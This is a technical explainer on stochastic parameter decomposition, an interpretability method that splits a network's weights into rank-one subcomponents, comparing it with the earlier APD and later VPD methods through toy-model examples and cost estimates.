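# Stochastic parameter decomposition and learned causal importance

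## Splitting a network's weights into parts

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix of a trained neural network, a table of numbers adjusted during training, into a sum of very simple matrices. It looks for a split in which the network needs only a few of these simple matrices to compute its output on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025. All three worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, although Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

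Stochastic parameter decomposition is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a network has learned. This work usually begins by dividing the network into parts that people can study separately. The obvious parts, such as neurons and layers, work poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one computation can spread over many neurons or layers.

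In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPD's predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used gradients to estimate which parts mattered and never progressed beyond toy models. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used SPD's successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to decompose a small language model with 67 million parameters. The V comes from "adVersarial", since APD was already in use.

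Most earlier work decomposes activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it runs. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to studying a program's runtime variables without reading its source code. A post from Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argues that activations also contain statistical patterns from the data that the network may never use, whereas the weights contain the network's whole functional structure.

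### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, a weight matrix W multiplies the incoming list x, so that each outgoing number is a weighted sum of the incoming ones. The layer then adds a constant, the bias, to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations vary with the input.

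Suppose one row of a weight matrix is (2, −1) and the bias is zero. The incoming list (3, 1) gives 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, which the ReLU passes on. The list (1, 3) gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. For the second list, shrinking both weights by the same factor, or setting them to zero, would not change what the rest of the network receives. Parameter decomposition exploits the fact that a network does not use all its weights on every input.

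One can also write the entries of all the matrices one after another as a single vector. A network with a 2-by-5 matrix and a 5-by-2 matrix has 20 weights, so it is one point in a 20-dimensional parameter space. A parameter component is a vector in the same space, meant to hold one mechanism of the network. Braun and colleagues give the example of a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but together they still form one vector. Weakening the network along that vector should change the output on prompts that call for the fact, but no others.

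Neither APD nor SPD decomposes the biases. Both treat them as one extra component that is active on every input.

### Rank-one matrices

The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, written uvᵀ, where the vector u is its output direction and the vector v is its input direction. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. For example, if u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2), the rows of uvᵀ are (3, 6) and (1, 2).

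Multiplying an input by this matrix means taking the inner product of the input with v, then scaling u by that number. For the input (2, 1), the inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so the output is 4 × (3, 1) = (12, 4). For the input (2, −1), the inner product is zero and so is the output. Every output is a multiple of (3, 1). Researchers therefore say that a rank-one matrix "reads" one direction and "writes" another.

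In SPD, a subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, and several subcomponents may together form one parameter component. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. SPD allows more subcomponents than the rank because of superposition. For example, it may split a 2-by-5 matrix into five or twenty subcomponents, even though the matrix has rank two at most.

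### Superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, typically as a direction in its activation space. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than two features in it if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in a network small enough to draw, and that network later became the standard test case for parameter decomposition.

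The network receives five numbers, one per feature, and has to reproduce them after compressing them to two dimensions. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2-by-5 matrix whose columns are the directions of the five features. What it learns depends on how often the features are absent. When they are nearly always present, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important features and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

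Suppose the five columns have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and one feature is on at strength 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two features opposite. The four unwanted values are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones and a slightly negative bias removes the rest. The bias also weakens the correct output, but longer columns can compensate. Rarity matters because when several features are on at once, their interference can add up and this method begins to fail. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that, in the same kind of network, the directions must overlap once the represented features outnumber the dimensions.

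### Ablation and the change in output

To find out whether a piece of a network matters, researchers ablate it, which means that they scale it down while the network runs. If a weight matrix is the sum of the subcomponents u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ and so on, the ablated matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each m is a mask, normally between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the subcomponent whole, 0 removes it, and 0.4 leaves two fifths of it.

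Removing a subcomponent can leave the output unchanged for two reasons. The activations may contain nothing along the direction v, as with the input (2, −1) above, or a later step may erase what the subcomponent writes. In the pentagon network, for example, the piece of Wᵀ that serves an opposite feature writes −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without that piece, the ReLU would receive only the slightly negative bias and would still output zero.

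Judging whether an ablation is harmless requires a measure of how far it moves the output. For networks that return plain numbers, this is usually the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. If the target model (the trained network under study) returns (1, 0) and the ablated version returns (0.8, 0.1), the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.01, so the error is 0.025. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all tokens, where P is the original probability and Q is the new one. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If there are two possible tokens and ablation changes their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.19.

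### The three requirements

APD and SPD, along with VPD, are forms of linear parameter decomposition. Its aim is to write the target model's parameter vector as a sum of parameter components, each of which is one of the model's mechanisms. Braun and colleagues set three requirements, which they drew from the principle that the best description of something is the shortest one:

- Weight faithfulness: the components add up to the weights of the target model. (Both papers of 2025 say simply "faithfulness".)
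- Minimality: on each input, as few components as possible are necessary to reproduce the output.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, in that it spans few matrices and has low rank in each.

Without the simplicity requirement, the other two could be met trivially by taking the entire network as the only component, as Sharkey explained in a podcast interview, Filan's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). That component adds up to the weights, and no input needs more than one component, but the decomposition reveals nothing about how the network works. APD discouraged such solutions with a penalty on rank. SPD gets simplicity mostly from its building blocks, each a rank-one piece of one matrix, which is already about as simple as a piece can be.

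Minimality counts the components used on each input, and Filan asked why it should not count the total instead. A decomposition that uses components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another scores three each time, although it has six components. Sharkey answered that a small total is desirable too. He expected training to produce it indirectly, because components that imitate the target model would merge wherever the model uses the same weights for both inputs. This assumes that there is a correct decomposition to converge on, and Sharkey said he was undecided whether there is one or whether researchers simply prefer the shortest account.

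The requirements also conflict with each other, so in practice each becomes a term in a training objective, with a weight that the researcher chooses. Some networks may not be divisible in this way. If a network used all its mechanisms equally on every input, no choice of components could satisfy minimality in an informative way. The mechanisms must also combine by addition in parameter space, an assumption that Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. They found that it approximately held in their toy models, and they regard whether it holds for larger networks as an empirical question.

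### Why adding up to the weights is not enough

Weight faithfulness by itself leaves the choice of parts almost entirely open, even though it can be checked number by number and so sounds like the strictest of the three requirements. A matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns every input unchanged. The table gives three ways to split it into two rank-one pieces and counts how many pieces are needed to get the right output on four inputs.

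| Split | First piece (rows) | Second piece (rows) | On (1, 0) | On (0, 1) | On (1, 1) | On (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (½, ½), (½, ½) | (½, −½), (−½, ½) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (0, −1), (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three splits are perfectly faithful to the weights. Every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane gives another split like A and B, and pairs that are not perpendicular give splits like C. Choosing between them requires knowing the network's inputs. If the inputs all lie along the two axes, A is best, because each input needs only one piece. If they lie along the diagonals, B is best for the same reason. If they point in all directions, nearly every input needs both pieces under any of the three splits, so minimality doesn't favor any of them.

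The pentagon network is another example, this time with more pieces than the rank. Its 2-by-5 matrix W can be split into two rank-one pieces, one for each row, but most features need both. It can also be split into five pieces, one for each column, so that an input with one feature switched on needs exactly one. The split into columns has more pieces in total but uses fewer at a time, as long as features seldom occur together. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, could not find this split because it returns no more pieces than the rank and ignores what later layers do with the result. Bushnaq and colleagues use this comparison to illustrate VPD.

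Braun and colleagues describe how a decomposition can meet both weight faithfulness and minimality without reflecting how the target model works. If the target model can do a hundred tasks, one could train a separate network of the same shape for each task and use the hundred networks' weights as components. Adding one last component, equal to the target model's weights minus the sum of the other hundred, makes the components sum exactly to the target model's weights. On every input, a single component gives the correct answer when all the others are off.

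This construction fails when the supposedly irrelevant components are switched partly back on. If the right specialist is combined with half of the leftover component and a third of some other specialist, the network's weights are a meaningless mixture and the output will generally be wrong. If those components were really unused, the mixture would have made no difference. So it must be possible to ablate the unneeded components in any combination and to any degree, not just all at once. The VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues lists this as a separate requirement, mechanistic faithfulness. The requirement also prevents two components from being treated as unimportant because their effects on the output cancel. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

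## Why gradient attributions were given up

Checking mechanistic faithfulness directly takes a lot of computation. With 130 parameter components, there are more than 10³⁹ combinations of components switched fully on or off, and each would need a separate run of the network on every input. Braun and colleagues therefore designed APD to estimate each component's effect from gradients, which a computer can calculate for all the weights at once. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey designed SPD, they dropped these estimates, along with APD's fixed number of components per input and its penalty on rank.

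### APD's training step

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one weight changes slightly and everything else stays the same. To score a parameter component P on an input, APD runs the target model once and computes the gradient of each output with respect to every weight. For each output, it multiplies each weight's gradient by P's entry for that weight and adds up the products. The sum is a first-order estimate of how much removing P would change that output. It is correct if the gradient stays constant between the full weights and the weights without P.

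The attribution score combines these estimates into one number:

A(P) = √[ (1/d) × Σₒ (gₒ · P)² ]

Here d is the number of outputs, gₒ is the list of slopes for output o, and gₒ · P is the sum of products just described. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects on different outputs from cancelling.

Suppose a network has one weight, y = wx, where w = 3 is the sum of two components, 2 and 1. On the input x = 2, the slope of y with respect to w is 2. Multiplying each component by this slope gives scores of 4 and 2. Removing the larger component lowers y from 6 to 2, a change of 4. The score matches the change exactly here because y is linear in w.

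APD then keeps the k components with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and runs the network a second time with the sum of the kept components as its weights. Training adjusts these components so that the second output is closer to the target model's. In practice, k is an average over a batch (a group of inputs processed together). With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, APD keeps the 2,621 highest scores in the whole batch, so one input may get three components and another none. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match some of the target model's hidden activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

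The objective has two other terms. One penalises departures from weight faithfulness. The other, the simplicity penalty, is meant to give the kept components low rank. Rank is a whole number, so training cannot lower it gradually. APD instead penalises a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition finds. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. APD raises each singular value to a power p, no greater than 1, and adds up the results. With p = 0.5, two singular values of ½ give a penalty of about 1.41, while a single one of 1 gives a penalty of 1, so training favours one strong piece over two weak ones.

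### Where the slope misleads

Most networks are not linear, and a very small one is enough to break the estimate. Let

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

When a and b are nonnegative, this equals min(a + b, 1), so the output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. Suppose one component supplies a = 1 and another supplies b = 1.

| Components kept | a + b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
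| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both components are present, a small change in either a or b moves the two ReLUs by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The slope of y is therefore zero with respect to both a and b. Both components get a score of zero and rank last, although removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

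Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this function to show that removing one input at a time has the same problem as gradients. Each input gets an attribution of zero because the other is sufficient by itself. APD would therefore have missed both components even if it had exactly measured the effect of removing each one.

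A technique called integrated gradients does better by averaging the slope while scaling a and b up together from zero. The slope is 1 for the first half of the scaling and 0 for the second, so each component gets ½, and the two attributions add up to the output of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the averaging takes extra computation and can still give highly misleading results in other cases. Braun and colleagues suggested integrated gradients as a possible improvement to APD, along with learning a mask for each component on each input, which is closer to what SPD does.

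Slopes can also make a part look too important. Another example from Shrikumar and colleagues is a single ReLU with a bias of −10. An input of 10.1 gives an output of 0.1. The slope is 1, so the first-order estimate of the input's effect is 10.1, about a hundred times the real change in output from removing the input.

Gradient attributions can fail in similar ways in language models. Researchers who study these models often use attribution patching, which makes the same kind of first-order estimate for activations instead of weights. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important parts of a model.

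One reason is saturation in attention, the step that sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and once a share is close to 1, its gradient is close to zero. For example, if two tokens compete and one leads by a score of 6, its share is 99.8%. Based on the gradient, removing the lead should lower the share by about 1.5 percentage points, but the share actually falls to 50%.

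The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel, so a small error in one can cause a large error in the total. Suppose a part raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.999, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

Even so, attribution patching did much better than the other fast methods that Kramár and colleagues compared. They recommend using it to shortlist the parts with the highest scores, then running real interventions on those parts. The interventions catch parts that score too high, but an important part with a low score may never reach the shortlist. APD has no such check on individual components, because its second run tests the chosen ones only as a group. When the group fails, APD trains those components instead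 of choosing others.

The effect of a single removal can be estimated more accurately. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the curve at the part itself. When they corrected only for the local curve, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Their method accounts for how the slope changes through the rest of the network, and it reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, it estimates the effect of changing one part at a time. In the min(a + b, 1) network that effect is zero, so even a perfect correction would leave both components with a score of zero.

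Some researchers working on parameter decomposition kept using gradients. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decomposed the gradients themselves and named the reliance on local approximation as a limitation.

### How a wrong score trains the wrong component

In APD, an error in the scores changes the components themselves, because the scores determine which components training adjusts. Suppose the network above has a second output and a third component, which contributes 0.1 to that output. The third component also holds 5% of the weight that produces a, and the component for a holds the other 95%.

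On the same input as before, the components for a and b still score zero, while the third scores about 0.07 because of its effect on the second output. If k is 1, APD keeps only the third component. In the second run, a is 0.05 and b is 0, so y is 0.05 instead of 1. The slope of y is no longer zero at this point, and training increases the third component's share of the weight behind a. The shares must add up to the original weight, so the share held by the component for a shrinks. The third component gradually takes over the role of the component for a, which is unrelated to its own original role. It also keeps scoring highest on such inputs because of its effect on the second output.

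Bushnaq and colleagues argue that systematic errors in attribution bias the training signal, which can be catastrophic when only a very particular set of components is correct. The argument is good, but neither paper shows that it explains APD's actual mistakes. Braun and colleagues list gradient attributions only as a possible reason for the method's fragility. In a short summary for Apollo Research, they say they suspect the choice of the top k left some mechanisms mixed together.

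### The trouble with a fixed k

One of APD's test cases was a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues call a toy model of compressed computation. Each function has its own input feature, which is active 1% of the time. An input has one active feature on average, but about 37% of inputs have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more, so no single number of components suits every input.

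Sharing slots across a batch helps only partly, because the number of active features also varies between batches. With k = 1, about half of all batches contain more active features than slots, so components tend to learn two functions each, which lets one slot serve both. Braun and colleagues chose k = 1.28 to make such shortages very rare. That left about 28 spare slots per hundred inputs, and APD filled them by splitting some functions across several components. When the researchers then allowed only one component per input, the error was large for many features. Training with k = 1 reduced this splitting but produced more components that held two functions.

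The researchers knew how often each feature was active in these toy models, but this did not determine k. The table compares the average number of active features with the k that Braun and colleagues used. The hand-coded network computes four functions, each with its own on/off input.

| Toy model | Average number of features on | k |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 |
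| Compressed computation, 100 features | 1 | 1.28 |
| Hand-coded network, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 |

APD requires choosing k, the number of mechanisms a typical input uses, but nobody knows this number in advance for a real language model. The two papers differ on how much a poor choice matters. Bushnaq and colleagues call APD's results very sensitive to k, and they attribute one decomposition they consider wrong to a badly chosen value. The APD paper also reports that k has a significant influence on the results, but less than the weights of the loss terms.

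The cut-off causes a further problem. A component outside the top k is multiplied by zero in the second run, so it receives no training signal from the output error, even if including it would have corrected that error. Its only signal in that step comes from the weight faithfulness term, which does not depend on the input. The cut-off is also abrupt: if two components score 0.500 and 0.499 and only one slot is left, a tiny change in the weights can change which one is included in the second run.

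Many components also "died" during training, after which no input could activate them. To recover 100 functions, Braun and colleagues started with 130 components for the one-layer network and 200 for a two-layer version. They also tried penalising the attribution scores directly, without k, but their early attempts worked less well, for reasons they did not identify.

### Why the simplicity penalty shrinks components

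The simplicity penalty was meant to reduce the number of nonzero singular values, but it also falls whenever a singular value gets smaller. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking a component that already has rank one and cannot become simpler.

Suppose the correct component has a single singular value of 1, and training can scale it to some size s. If the error from the wrong size is (1 − s)² and the penalty is 0.2 × s, the total is smallest at s = 0.9. The component points in the right direction but is 10% too small. A weaker penalty would shrink it less, but any penalty of this form shrinks it somewhat.

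This conflicts with weight faithfulness, because if one component is 10% too small, others must supply the missing part. APD applies the simplicity penalty only to the components it keeps on a given input. A component that is switched off can therefore hold the missing tenth without adding to the penalty on that input, even if its own mechanism is unrelated. As a result, some of each mechanism can end up in components where it doesn't belong.

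Bushnaq and colleagues blame shrinkage on this penalty. Braun and colleagues were less definite in the APD paper, where the components of the superposition model did come out too short. They speculated that the penalty had to be traded off against reconstructing the output, and suspected that interference between features made this worse, because components learned small amounts of each other's mechanisms to reproduce the noise. For the compressed computation model, they attributed much of the shrinkage to spare slots, which spread one function over several components. These causes could all operate together, and neither paper measures them separately.

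### Four explanations for SPD's robustness

SPD needed less tuning than APD on the toy models that both papers studied, and it also worked on some where APD failed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest four reasons:

- SPD has no k. A small trained network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, so the number in use can vary freely. Researchers still have to choose how strongly to penalise importance, but the paper describes this setting as much more forgiving. In an ideal case, with no noise and no effect at all from inactive mechanisms, an arbitrarily small penalty would be enough.
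- Every subcomponent can receive a training signal on every input. SPD draws masks at random, so even a subcomponent with a predicted importance of zero is almost always partly present. If the prediction is wrong, the error in the output can correct it.
- SPD has no simplicity penalty, since its pieces have rank one from the start. It penalises the predicted importance instead of the size of the weights. This can push an importance from 1 down to 0.95, but that only permits masks as low as 0.95 and does not make the subcomponent itself any smaller.
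- SPD does not estimate the effect of an ablation from slopes. It carries out ablations during training and measures how far the output moves.

The paper presents these as hypotheses, and none of its experiments tests them separately. SPD differs from APD in all four respects at once. Researchers would have to change one at a time to separate their effects, for example by keeping APD's components and simplicity penalty but replacing its gradient scores with trained predictions. SPD also still needs tuning. Goodfire acknowledges that it has "non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings, and the penalty on importance ranged from 0.003 to 0.000005 across the toy models.

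An experiment in the APD paper suggests that some of the improvement did not depend on giving up gradients or the top k. Braun and colleagues kept both when they ran APD on the two-layer network, but limited each component to rank one in every matrix. Components no longer learned two functions each, because that would have required a higher rank. The splitting of single functions across several components also almost disappeared, although k was still 1.28.

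## Rank-one subcomponents and what they cost

SPD writes each weight matrix W of the target model as a sum of C rank-one subcomponents, or outer products:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

The researcher chooses C before training. If W has m rows and n columns, each u has m entries and each v has n. Training adjusts these vectors while W stays fixed.

At the start of training, the pieces do not add up to W. The weight faithfulness loss, which SPD took over unchanged from APD, pulls them towards it:

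L = (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢⱼ − Ŵᵢⱼ)²

Here Ŵ is the sum of the pieces, Σ runs over every entry of every matrix, and N is the number of weights in the target model. Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pieces add up to a matrix with the rows (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 1). Two entries are each off by 0.1, so the loss is (0.1² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.005.

Because this is only a penalty, a small gap usually remains. VPD closes this gap by giving each matrix one extra piece, Δ, equal to W minus the sum of the subcomponents. Δ can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. To guard against this, Bushnaq and colleagues penalise Δ's size and always treat it as unimportant, so that training ablates it freely.

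### More pieces than the rank

The number of subcomponents, C, must be allowed to exceed the matrix's rank. The pentagon network's matrix, which we split into five columns earlier, needs five subcomponents for each feature to use only one, because a subcomponent can only output multiples of its own u and the five columns lie on five different lines.

The same holds for any matrix that writes features in superposition, since it has more column directions than its rank. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with VPD, they gave 3,584 subcomponents to each 3072-by-768 matrix, whose rank is at most 768. But they gave only 512 each to two of the attention matrices in every layer, which are 768 by 768. A sum of 512 rank-one pieces cannot equal a matrix of rank 768, so Δ has to hold any remainder.

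Nobody knows the right number of subcomponents, C, in advance, but a wrong guess does less harm than a wrong k did in APD, where k set how many components each input could use on average. Spare subcomponents can stay unused. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with too many and checking each one's average causal importance after a trial run, which usually shows a sharp break between used and unused subcomponents. In their experience, training works best when C is within about a factor of two of the number needed.

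### What one piece can do

A rank-one piece can implement a rule such as "to the extent that the input points this way, add that to the output". This is enough to link one direction to another, but not to rotate anything. Take a quarter turn in the plane, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). A single rank-one piece returns zero for every input perpendicular to its v, and all its outputs lie on one line. A rotation returns zero only for the input zero, and its outputs fill the plane. It therefore takes two pieces:

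| | Rows | Output for (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, x) |
| Second piece | (0, −1), (0, 0) | (−y, 0) |
| Sum | (0, −1), (1, 0) | (−y, x) |

The network needs both pieces unless x or y is zero. Infinitely many other pairs add up to the same rotation, so neither piece means much by itself. The two pieces together form the mechanism, and a later clustering step, separate from SPD, has to group them.

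A mechanism that spans several matrices needs at least one subcomponent for each matrix. Each subcomponent adds to the minimality penalty, so a computation spread over three layers is penalised more than the same computation in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that SPD favours single-layer mechanisms for this reason, as APD did through its simplicity penalty. They suggest that each subcomponent could instead span every matrix in the network, with rank one in each.

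A single subcomponent can also combine features that should be separate. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions, with columns w and −w. One subcomponent with u = w and v = (1, −1) serves both. If the features never occur together, each input needs one subcomponent whether or not this one is split in two, so splitting it would not improve minimality. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions, where subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along v or against it. VPD therefore adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

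### Memory

Each APD component spans all the network's weights, so it can take as much memory as the target model. A rank-one subcomponent of an m-by-n matrix takes only m + n numbers. For a 3072-by-768 matrix, that is 3,840 numbers, about 614 times fewer than the matrix's 2,359,296 entries.

The one-layer compressed computation model has two matrices, one 50 by 1,000 and the other 1,000 by 50, with 100,000 weights in total. One hundred full-size APD components, one for each function, would hold 10 million numbers. A rank-one subcomponent of either matrix is stored as two vectors with 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 numbers, so one hundred subcomponents per matrix hold 210,000 in total. SPD also trains a predictor for each subcomponent, a network with one input, 16 hidden units and one output. Each predictor has 49 parameters, including biases, so the 200 predictors add 9,800.

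The comparison simplifies what APD did. Braun and colleagues used 130 components, and they stored each matrix as a sum of outer products so that they could penalise its rank efficiently. This doesn't reduce storage if the components may have full rank, because 50 outer products of this size take 52,500 numbers, while the matrix itself takes only 50,000.

The reduction in parameters comes from the rank limit, not from random masks or learned importance. The two-layer model has four matrices with 25,000 weights each, so 200 full-size components would have 20 million parameters. Braun and colleagues' rank-one version of APD needed only 820,000 if it also used 200 components. SPD used 400 subcomponents per matrix on this model, for a total of 1.64 million parameters.

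How memory grows depends on how many pieces a larger network needs. Braun and colleagues estimate that APD's memory would grow as roughly N² in the worst case for a network with N weights, since the number of components could grow in proportion to N. For a square matrix with d rows, C subcomponents hold 2dC numbers, which stays a fixed multiple of the d² weights if C grows in proportion to d. Even if C grew in proportion to d², memory would grow as d³, or N^1.5, which is still less than APD's worst case.

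The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD is closer to the favourable case. Its 24 decomposed matrices contain 28.3 million weights, and the 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, a little over four times as many. Ten thousand full-size components for the same matrices would contain 283 billion numbers.

### Computation per training step

SPD first runs the target model once, which gives the correct output and the activations from which it predicts causal importance. For each set of random masks, it then runs the network once with every matrix masked and once more for each matrix, with only that matrix masked. The reconstruction losses compare all these outputs with the target model's. For L matrices and S sets of masks, the number of runs is

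1 + S × (1 + L).

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one set of masks was enough, so the one-layer model, with two matrices, takes four runs per training step, and the three-layer model, with six, takes eight. Each masked run also requires a backward pass, which computes gradients by working back from the output.

APD needed only two forward passes, but its attributions took one backward pass for each output. The compressed computation model needed 100 backward passes, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,277 would need 50,277. Braun and colleagues thought a random sampling technique might reduce this to a single pass.

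SPD needs a lot of compute in deep networks because it masks the matrices one at a time. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of matrices and the length of each run, so this masking takes four times as much compute. With 24 matrices, SPD would need 26 runs per step.

VPD removes most of these runs. At each token, it masks a random number of matrices, from one to all of them, and leaves the rest whole, so a single run covers masks on one matrix, on several or on all. VPD also searches for especially damaging masks, which takes three further runs per step in the language model experiment. Including the target model's own run, the total is about five runs per step. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that deeper models may need a longer search.

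Each masked run also takes more computation than a normal one. To apply a masked matrix, the computer takes the inner product of the input with every v, multiplies each result by its mask, and adds up the u vectors weighted by these products. With 3,584 subcomponents in a 3072-by-768 matrix, this takes about 13.8 million multiplications per token, compared with 2.4 million for the original matrix.

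### The growing cost of the predictor

In the toy models, the causal importance function adds very little overhead, because each predictor receives only the inner product of the input with its own subcomponent's v. Bushnaq and colleagues expected larger networks to need a more expressive function, since whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what happens elsewhere in the network. VPD uses one large shared network that receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every token in the text. Based on its published dimensions, this shared network has about 540 million parameters, not counting biases.

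| | One-layer toy model, SPD | Small language model, VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Weights decomposed | 100,000 | 28.3 million |
| Numbers in the subcomponents | 210,000 | 121 million |
| Parameters in the causal importance function | 9,800 | about 540 million |
| The same, per subcomponent | 49 | about 13,900 |

The predictor is eight times the size of the target language model, which has 67 million parameters including its vocabulary table. The decomposition used about 13 billion training tokens, and the target model used 52 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the target model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger target models to need larger predictors.

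Every subcomponent also needs an importance value and a mask at every token. A batch in this experiment had 64 texts of 512 tokens each, which makes about 1.3 billion importance values per training step.

### What "scales better" means

Bushnaq and colleagues describe SPD as more scalable than APD. This can mean that SPD uses less memory, needs less tuning, or has been used to decompose larger networks, and the evidence for each is different.

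The memory advantage follows from arithmetic, but it didn't matter much in the toy models, because ten million numbers at four bytes each take up about 40 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed APD's struggles with networks of more than two layers to its sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training.

The evidence on tuning comes from a handful of networks. Apart from C and the optimiser settings, SPD has five hyperparameters: three loss weights, the exponent in the minimality penalty and the number of mask samples. SPD needed less tuning than APD, but its results for the two- and three-layer models still depended on the random seed. Braun and colleagues had fewer problems with APD in their larger toy models, perhaps because features interfere less in more dimensions, so larger networks are not necessarily harder to tune.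 For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting on a new model. The weight of the minimality penalty and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the search for damaging masks, typically take the most work.

The largest network in the SPD paper was deeper than the largest in the APD paper but barely larger. The three-layer model has 102,000 weights in its decomposed matrices, and APD had already decomposed models with 100,000. Other researchers later applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody had used SPD on a full language model before they introduced VPD. When they tried to train with random masks alone at that scale, they ran into problems that had not appeared in the toy models.

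## What causal importance means

SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every input. This is the lowest value the subcomponent's mask can take without changing the network's output, whatever permitted values the other masks take. A trained network predicts g, but Bushnaq and colleagues define it independently of that predictor, by how ablation affects the output.

### The definition

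Suppose subcomponent c has importance g_c on an input x. Its permitted masks are

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) × r_c, with 0 ≤ r_c ≤ 1.

As r_c goes from 0 to 1, the mask goes from g_c to 1. The masked subcomponents add up to a new set of weights, W′(r). The importances are valid for x if

f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W) for every r,

where f(x | W) is the output of the network with weights W. "Every r" means that each r_c varies independently of the others.

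For example, suppose three subcomponents have importances of 1, 0.4 and 0. The first mask must be 1, the second can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and the third can be anything from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5 for all three, the masks are 1, 0.7 and 0.5. Every permitted combination of masks has to give the same output.

The permitted masks form a box with one dimension for each subcomponent. At one corner, all masks are 1, which gives the target model. At the opposite corner, every mask equals its subcomponent's importance, which gives the most heavily ablated network permitted. Each point in the box gives a set of weights for the original architecture, and the output must be the same at every point. In a language model, every token has its own box, so the masked network can use different weights at different tokens of the same text.

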